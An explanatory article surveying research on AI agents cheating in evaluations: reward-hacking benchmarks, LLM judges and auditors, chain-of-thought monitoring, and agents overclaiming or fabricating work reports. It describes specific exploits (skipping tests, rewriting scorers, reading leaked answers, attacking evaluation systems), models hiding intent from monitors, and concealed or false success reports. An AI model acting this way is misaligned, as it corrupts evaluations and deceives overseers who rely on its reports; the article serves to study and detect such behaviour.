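| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

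The second column is the most realistic, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but rarely knows which loopholes exist. The later columns show that most models obey a specific prohibition, which helps only with loopholes that are already known.

The log shows that a model opened a file, but not that it did anything wrong. The folder's note, as published, describes what the files are for and does not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user that this was why its solution matched the reference, and offered to redo the work without them. An owner would probably want to know about this but might not call it cheating.

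A more serious limitation is that the log covers only the planted files, so an agent that exploits some other weakness in the task and never opens the folder counts as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore describe their method as "sound but not complete" and their rates as lower bounds. A model that learned to recognise planted files could also avoid them while using shortcuts nobody had thought of.

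Benchmarks of this kind can also produce very different cheating rates for the same models and rank them differently. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on the two earlier benchmarks, the models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* and on at most 2% of those in *EvilGenie*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on the impossible tasks.

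### Harder work brings more cheating

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests for shortcuts that common test setups leave open, such as access to grading scripts and data about the answers in the agent's workspace. Software logs every command and file access, and fixed rules sort suspicious behaviour into six categories, including tampering, using leaked answers and inventing the output of a skipped step. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

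Each task also has a harder variant with the same shortcuts, but with larger datasets, tighter limits and misleading extra files that add to the work of solving it legitimately. Successful runs that didn't use a shortcut took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard variants, compared with 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard variants. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero, and from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models. The Claude increases are too small to be conclusive individually, but the overall pattern shows that the absence of exploits on easy tasks is weak evidence that a model won't use them on hard ones.

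Thaman checked the rules by reading 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three flags were wrong, and he found no exploits among the unflagged runs. But finding none in 50 is statistically compatible with exploits in almost 6% of unflagged runs. Since the rules flagged only 6.5% of all runs, there could be nearly twice as many exploits as reported.

Closing the loopholes by restricting access to files, checking outputs more strictly, verifying each step and randomising intermediate results reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks that the agents solved hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The final exploit rate may be an underestimate, since the rules used to detect exploits might miss new ones.

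### Judges on other people's data

An LLM judge needs no planted files, so a developer can use one on ordinary work. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges detect different kinds of cheating. It combines 11 public datasets into a collection of 92,761 rows, released in October 2026. Most rows are multiple-choice questions, but the main test of judges used 5,021 longer examples from six of the datasets. These were either single answers or long records of agents using tools.

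The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an average AUROC of 0.962, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of the honest examples. Among the judges that covered every source, the four strongest did much worse on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long tool-using runs, than on the other sources.

| Judge | Accuracy on the four other sources | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|
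| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The share of reward hacks that those four judges caught fell by 25 to 28 percentage points. Length may be the cause, but the sources also differ in subject, format and how their creators labelled the examples. Quan and colleagues do not claim to have separated these effects. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, so a stronger one might do better.

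Extra training did not reliably help. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the six sources and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each source. Its AUROC rose on five of the six, in one case from 0.75 to 0.98, but fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on the School of Reward Hacks dataset. A developer who buys or trains a judge should therefore test it on labelled runs from their own agents.

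### Auditing scores that people already use

Developers choose models partly by their benchmark scores, so an undetected shortcut can mislead many people at once. In September 2026, researchers at the data company Scale AI published an audit of 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass "unearned" if the agent did not really do the task. They call an unearned pass a violation only if the record also shows how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade.

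A program first scans each run for suspicious signs, such as visits to outside websites. An LLM judge then gives a verdict, and a second judge tries to overturn it. If they disagree, a different model decides. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs to check this procedure. They agreed on 31, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. The researchers disagreed on the other eight, presumably the hardest, so those runs can't be used to check the judges.

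The most common violation was finding the official solution in the project's version history, the record of changes to its code. The table shows the share of passed tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, in which at least one passing run involved a violation.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
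| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

Luo and colleagues warn against concluding that each company's models became more dishonest and then less so, because the runs did not all have the same access to the internet and the version history. The newest models may have had fewer opportunities to cheat. They also passed fewer tasks, but that explains only a small part of the fall in violation rates. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%.

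Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks, and one of the repairs shows that blocking one cheat can leave another open. They blocked access to a protected file through the version history, and repeating the recorded commands no longer worked. But when they ran new agents on the task, an agent found another copy of the file in one of seven attempts. After they removed that copy, no agent reached the protected material in the next set of attempts.

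### Cheats that spread after rejection

Agents that work in teams often read one another's code, so one agent's cheating can influence the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and analysis in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one wrong expected answer in its tests. They were instructed not to special-case the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

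GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated. In another experiment, cheating fell only from 96% to 68% with an added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record had marked as rejected from the start.

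Vaid then used an AI reviewer to decide which code to accept. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents that next saw them there went on to cheat.

When a cheat is accepted, other agents see that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Seeing that it is allowed can be enough to make them cheat. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read it. When a cheat is rejected, other agents no longer see that cheating is allowed, but they can still see how it was done. This is especially useful to them in these experiments because correct code always fails the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat may be their only example of code that passes.

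Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came early. When the record contained a single cheat and no labels, 61 of 80 unwarned agents cheated. One warning cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Cheating did not always spread between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents might also copy cheats less often when honest code can pass.

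A detector that rejects a cheat may protect the score without stopping the next agent from copying the cheat. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and warning the team before the code is accepted. Admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it.

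## GPT-5.6 Sol: finding cheating in transcripts and reasoning

In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure how well OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could do software work. The same runs gave three very different results, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated. METR had to find the cheating itself because the tasks, unlike benchmarks built to expose cheating, were meant to measure ability.

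### One set of runs, three results

METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR had access to the model's full chain of thought,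 but in its post it does not explain how it reviewed the transcripts or give error rates for the review.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The first would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the last is nearly seven working weeks.

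A small example shows how the counting affects the result. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with $s = 4$ honest successes, $h = 3$ honest failures and $c = 3$ cheats. Its success rate is then one of the following:

$$\frac{s}{s+h+c} = 40\% \qquad\qquad \frac{s}{s+h} \approx 57\% \qquad\qquad \frac{s+c}{s+h+c} = 70\%$$

The differences grow if the model cheats more on longer tasks. The middle row of the next table shows the ten runs above, and all the rows are hypothetical.

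| Length of task | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheats | Rate with cheats as failures | Rate without cheats | Rate with cheats as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

Interpolating between the rows on a logarithmic scale, and counting cheats as failures, gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 2.5 hours. Excluding them raises this to about 5.4 hours. If cheats count as successes, the success rate never falls to 50%, so estimating the time horizon would require extrapolating to tasks longer than any the model attempted. METR's figure of 270 hours is also an extrapolation, since its longest tasks take about a day.

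Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those runs as on the others. This overestimates the model's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it. It also leaves less data. In the example, only four of the ten runs on the longest task remain. METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

Counting cheats as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. I would still not treat 11.3 hours as a safe lower limit, because METR's reviewers may have missed some successful cheats and counted them as honest work. In the ten-run example, missing one cheat raises the strict score from 40% to 50%, while wrongly flagging one honest success lowers it to 30%.

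METR therefore relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

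An LLM monitor works from a prompt like the one Quan and colleagues used. The monitor receives a transcript and a description of reward hacking, and is told to reason carefully and then give a probability, from 0 to 100, that the user would want the run flagged. If the transcript includes the agent's chain of thought, the monitor can look for a stated plan to cheat as well as suspicious actions.

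In March 2025, OpenAI tested how much reading a model's chain of thought helps to detect cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes an experiment on what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model was being trained to add features to software, and its reward depended on passing tests. It discovered two exploits that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip the tests.

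The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. One copy saw everything, including the reasoning, and another saw only the actions and final outputs. Once the researchers knew about the two exploits, they searched for the exploits' characteristic text to work out what each monitor had caught.

| Exploit | Caught from actions alone | Caught from reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
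| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both | 60% | 95% |

Letting the monitors read the reasoning as well as the actions cut the overall miss rate from 40% to 5%. Precision was similar, at 81% with actions alone and 77% with reasoning. Both precision figures are probably too low, because the monitors looked for any kind of misbehaviour, while the text search used to check them detected only two kinds. A correct flag on any other kind would have counted as a false alarm.

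The gap is easy to understand for the first exploit, because programs end all the time and the command looks harmless unless the monitor knows why the agent used it. The agent's reasoning often explained why. In one run, the agent noticed that the tests checked only a certain function, remarked that a real solution would be hard, and decided to make the function always return "true". A monitor can understand a plan like that without being a better programmer than the agent, which is probably why GPT-4o could supervise a stronger model. Even GPT-4o-mini, which is a weaker programmer than GPT-4o, caught some of the cheating.

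The monitor also caught exploits that worked only on particular problems. Some agents decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution. Others wrote their own version of a whole software library to replace the functions that checked their answers. The researchers used these flags to repair the tasks during training. They rarely found exploits the monitor had missed, but they had not looked systematically, so the 95% figure applies only to two exploits that a text search can find.

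Baker and colleagues say this kind of monitoring works only if the reasoning contains the information needed to predict the behaviour and the monitor can understand it. For example, a monitor that reads only English could not follow an agent that reasons openly in French. When a monitor fails, it can be hard to tell which condition was not met. If another monitor succeeds on the same text, the information was there, but if every monitor fails, the information may be absent or they may all be unable to understand it.

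When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agent cheated less at first but eventually learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

### Cheating that the model does not mention

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), came to a less encouraging conclusion about newer models. AISI examined GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The model is supposed to hack its way to the flag, so hacking itself is not cheating. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model attacks something outside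 the task's scope or takes an action the rules forbid.

An LLM monitor read each run and labelled the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated its miss rate on cheating that people had found by hand. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

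The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer, and attacked systems that were not targets, including the ones they were running on. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI takes this to mean that the details of a model's training affect cheating more than its ability does.

AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model accurately reported an action that AISI counts as cheating but maintained that the rules allowed it. AISI accepts that this may be a genuine misunderstanding. The report is not falsified in such cases, because the model disclosed the action and disagreed only about the rule. But an owner who asks only "Did you cheat?" would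 learn little from the answer, so it is better to ask what the agent accessed and changed.

The reasoning was also an unreliable guide to whether a model had cheated. AISI could examine the full reasoning of only three of the five models, and those three often did not discuss the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

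This does not contradict the 95% that Baker and colleagues reported, because their more successful monitor read the actions as well as the reasoning, whereas AISI asked whether the reasoning alone would reveal the cheating. AISI's own monitor also read both. Still, the two results suggest that a developer should not assume that a 2025 figure holds for a model that writes less, or writes about different things.

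One of AISI's cases came to light through a security alert. A setup error had made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off the alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Such alerts work even if the model writes no reasoning and admits nothing, but only on systems where someone has set them up.

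AISI also has people review the transcripts before it publishes any measurement of a model's abilities. As far as it knows, no successful cheat has inflated its published results. It says that this review delays results, and that in the worst case cheating can make an evaluation worthless, as it nearly did for METR.

### When less cheating is found

METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour, reported it and shared incidents from its own use of the model. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these problems, it would probably also catch more dangerous ones, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR also said it might become more worried if future models seemed to behave much better, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents already involved concealment, including attempts to instruct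 another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects monitoring of the reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters. But he accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

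Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured a reward hacking rate of only 0.8% for the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, across 25 test scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model may really cheat less, which would be the natural reading if Gray Swan detected cheating by a method that doesn't depend on what the model writes, such as a log of protected files. If Gray Swan relied on the model's reasoning, the low rate would be much weaker evidence that it cheats less.

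Mantas Mazeika, who helped build a benchmark of cheating at the Center for AI Safety, gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. He told IT Brew, for *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, that developers may be unintentionally training models to hide from monitors, because a model that escapes the monitor keeps its reward. Baker and colleagues had raised a milder version of this worry about their own practice. They fixed only the loopholes that the monitor had helped them find, so training could gradually favour exploits that the monitor missed. They had seen no evidence of this.

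Silence about being tested is similarly ambiguous. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. According to Transformer, OpenAI cautioned that the model might have recognised the tests without writing it down.

One check is to compare tests with ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that behave well only when they think somebody is watching would be expected to do the opposite. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. The study can't show how a future model would behave, and it depends on detecting bad behaviour in real use, where there may be no reference answer.

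### Working out what the agents wanted

Transcripts are also the main evidence for why an agent did something. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and, in an August report, inferred from the logs that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. According to NDTV, OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity problem.

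Under both explanations, the agents were trying to do well in the test, not to harm Hugging Face. But which explanation is right affects what a developer should do next. Moving the answer files somewhere safer would help against agents looking for the answers, but it might do little against agents studying the scorer.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board that the agents had set up. No team could read all of that, so METR had AI agents do much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) collects the warnings that METR attached to the results. METR called its analysis agents "often-unreliable" and said that they may have made errors nobody caught. It also had no safeguard against deception by them.

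When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed transcripts, it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is the most relevant warning for a question about aims, because if an agent wrote that it was only studying the scorer, such a reviewer may repeat the claim as a finding. Agreement among a thousand such reviews would add little evidence, since they would all share the same fault. A better test would be to compare the stated aim with what the agents did, for example whether they opened answer files when they could and whether they used what they found.

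An AI reviewer might also protect the company that made it. *How good are slop vestigators*, a study published on the Alignment Forum, gave logs from the swarm of OpenAI agents to AI investigators. OpenAI's models often recognised that the logs could come from a swarm of agents, but they were less likely to conclude that the swarm came from inside OpenAI. The researchers then replaced "OpenAI" and "GPT" with "Anthropic" and "Claude" in the logs and changed the internet addresses to match. OpenAI's models were also less likely to blame Anthropic. This looks more like a general reluctance to name a culprit than bias towards OpenAI, but in either case an investigator's report would leave out who was responsible.

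### Auditing logs in bulk

Hall and Thompson wanted to know how well AI auditors would do if companies used them routinely. They used MALT, METR's collection of agent transcripts labeled by human reviewers, to repeat METR's earlier tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable. With that prompt, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the task.

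At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers had produced most of the sandbagging examples by telling a model to sabotage its work and then deleting that instruction from its reasoning, so the 80% figure may not hold for models that sandbag without being told to.

Some of the reward hacking was easy to spot. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming problem. The grader loaded some of the same software, so o3 rewrote the scoring function to make every submission pass, and its reasoning described all of this. Every auditor flagged the run. Even so, the results are much better than those Quan and colleagues got from mostly smaller judges on MALT and another set of long transcripts, probably partly because the auditors were stronger.

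A November news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives more exact figures for what appears to be the same study. GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. If the false alarm rate was 5%, this ratio would mean that about 3.3% of the runs contained reward hacking. Out of 10,000 runs, the auditor would then catch 323 of 330 hacks and wrongly flag about 484 honest runs.

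Precision would be even lower in ordinary use if misbehaviour is rarer there. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from its employees. If an auditor were equally accurate on such misbehaviour, fewer than one in twenty of its flags would be correct.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can allow for false alarms without identifying them. If $q$ is the share of runs that the auditor flags, $f$ its false alarm rate and $m$ its miss rate, the share that really contain misbehaviour is

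$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

In the example, the auditor flags 8.07% of the runs, so with $f = 5\%$ and $m = 2\%$ the formula gives back 3.3%. However, the formula requires an accurate value of $f$. If the auditor's false alarm rate were 4%, it would flag only 7.1% of the runs, and someone who still assumed 5% would estimate 2.3%.

An honest run can be hard to clear when the agent tries several approaches and fails, because the record may look much like an unsuccessful attempt to cheat. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests how well monitors tell the two apart, and finds that more capable monitors do it better. The researchers measured each monitor's capability by having it attempt a version of the task. A Gemini model succeeded in nine of ten attempts, a model with 8 billion parameters in two, and one with 3 billion in none. The exact rates are uncertain with so few attempts, but the ranking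 is clear enough. It makes sense that a monitor able to do the task is better at recognising an honest attempt, even though GPT-4o could follow a stronger model's openly stated plans.

METR's standard method counts both cheating and honest failures as failures, so mistaking an honest failure for cheating would not change the score. But this mistake would matter a lot to an owner deciding whether to keep using the agent. The study's main success criterion allows a monitor to flag up to 20% of honest failures, which would mean many false accusations if the agent often fails.

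An auditor is also more likely to notice a cheat that distorts the result more. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an audit reviews the work that agents submit, and a program separately recalculates each result on held-out data. The median difference between the claimed and recalculated results was 0.08 among the reward hacks that the audit flagged and 0.01 among those it missed. The missed hacks could still involve changing a file that the agent was supposed to leave alone, or using a method that behaved incorrectly on new data.

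## Work reports that do not match the work done

The transcript shows whether an agent took the actions it reported, and an end-state check shows whether the reported result exists.

Suppose the owner of the date program asks an agent to put the repaired version on her server, and the agent replies, "I installed the new version, and it is running." The two checks can disagree:

| What happened | Transcript check | End-state check |
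|---|---|---|
| The agent installed the new version and restarted the server, but the server's settings still pointed to the old version | passes | fails |
| The agent never ran the installation, but a colleague had installed the new version that morning | fails | passes |

In the first case, the agent described its actions accurately but was wrong about their effect. In the second, the owner has the result she wanted, but the agent falsely claimed a part in producing it, and next time there may be no colleague to do the work.

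### Claims of success and the end state

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the end state in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Using a list of typical phrases, Advani classed 616 of these failures (36%, or about 6% of all runs) as false successes, in which the agent claimed to have finished the task, and 753 as honest failures. The rest were ambiguous.

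False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False successes made up almost half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also inspect the system. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but results from a single domain aren't enough to establish that.

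LLM judges were poor at spotting false successes. Five judges were given the transcripts under several sets of instructions, and none scored an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept confidently worded claims whatever the outcome. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks left out of its training. If it flagged 100 runs out of 1,000 that included 70 false successes, about 50 of the flagged runs would be false successes.

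Advani also reports that the classifier catches four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs. That comparison looks unfair, because the published figures imply that nearly half the runs in the judge's sample were false successes. Flagging 10% of those runs can catch only about a fifth of the false successes. The classifier also depends on familiar wording. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

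Reports can also be wrong while the work is in progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents end each message to a tau2-bench customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and inspecting its state. In telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct tag at more than 90% of checkpoints before they acted and almost 90% after completion, but at no more than 12% in between. By contrast, once the researchers stripped the extra formatting from GPT-6 Astra's replies, its tags were correct at every checkpoint in the middle of a task but at only 48% after completion.

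Most of these errors understated progress. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed. One GPT-5.5 run succeeded even though both of its mid-task reports were wrong, so a good outcome does not show that the agent's reports were accurate.

### A repair that could not hold

A check of the end state can miss a failure if it runs too soon. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks that involve repairing a faulty online service. After the agent finishes, a program measures the service's speed and error rate for three minutes under continuing traffic. It also checks that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and that the agent has not damaged data or changed settings outside its task. Of 3,000 runs, 1,948 failed. In 782 of those, the agent's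 change was in place when the agent declared the job finished but did not last, so an immediate check of the settings would have missed the problem.

To test whether a false report could pass these checks, Fu and colleagues altered one task so that a process outside the agent's reach restored the fault about once a second, and no repair could last. They ran one agent configuration 17 times on this version and required it to state whether it had resolved the fault. It falsely reported success in 11 runs, all of which failed the end-state checks, and reported failure in the other 6. On the original task, the same configuration repaired the fault and reported this correctly in all 17 runs.

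Before each false report, the agent had tested the database by writing to it, and the write had succeeded because the fault had not yet returned. The reports were overconfident rather than falsified, since the test result supported the agent's claim. They would have been falsified if the agent had seen the fault return and still reported success. A reviewer checking the transcripts would probably have passed all 11 reports, unless they insisted on a second test a few seconds later.

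Fu and colleagues offer this as evidence about their checks, not about agents in general. The evidence is limited even for the checks, because every run involved the same fault. A three-minute test might miss a fault that recurs once an hour.

### When the agent has evidence against its report

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked. The researchers had set up each obstacle, so they knew what an honest answer had to disclose. GPT-5 judged whether the agents disclosed it.

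| Obstacle | What the agents did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Did not report the failure | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Did not report the problem | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
| There was no download tool | Fabricated the file | 22% | 5–43% |
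| The file to download did not exist | Fabricated the file | 45% | 0–70% |

Some of these reports were clearly falsified. In one case, the agent's log recorded "Dose found: None", but the agent then reported a specific dose. The fabrication figures exclude files that the agent had marked as synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote synthetic files but labelled them, which is why it scored 0% in the last row.

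Ordinary instructions strongly affected how often agents left failures unreported. Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Removing that requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures by 22 to 40 percentage points in the three models tested. Telling GLM-4.5 not to guess and to report any problem lowered its rate of concealment from 78% to 30%.

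*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) attributes much of this behaviour to unclear signals. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, its agents asserted a value that a tool had not returned or invented a reason for withholding one. When the tool's response explicitly marked the failure, they reported it honestly. Adding a sentence to the prompt that named a way to report failure cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. Unclear signals can't explain all of the results from Guo and colleagues, where broken tools returned error messages and many agents still did not report them.

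### File reviews that skipped files

An agent may also misreport a job it could have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to measure this. The paper defines overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do.

The benchmark has five scenarios, each with a set of files that fits in every model's context. The agent has to plan a software team's work from its backlog, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review a project's infrastructure settings, or decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The agent is also prompted to explain how it scoped its review. Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the last three, which left 1,140 runs.

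A program determines which files the agent read. For each file, it lists the lines that appear in no other file in the scenario. The file counts as read if at least one of those lines appears in the output of a tool used by the agent or by a subagent it delegated work to. A search that returns one of those lines is enough, but a directory listing that shows only the file's name is not.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then classifies what the agent claimed. It sees the final message, any saved report and the program's list of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript. Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%), which the judge divided as follows:

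| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly claimed to have read files in full, including at least one it had not touched | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If only explicit claims counted, Grok 4.6 would have the lowest share, at 9.8%, because it usually failed to mention the gap rather than denying it. Such omissions are still misleading because the prompt asked about the scope of the review.

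The rule for touching a file is lenient and can miss overclaiming. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and none of these runs counts as overclaiming, whatever the agent said. Smyth and colleagues also made the scenarios demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the 80.4% is weak evidence of how often agents mislead people on easier jobs.

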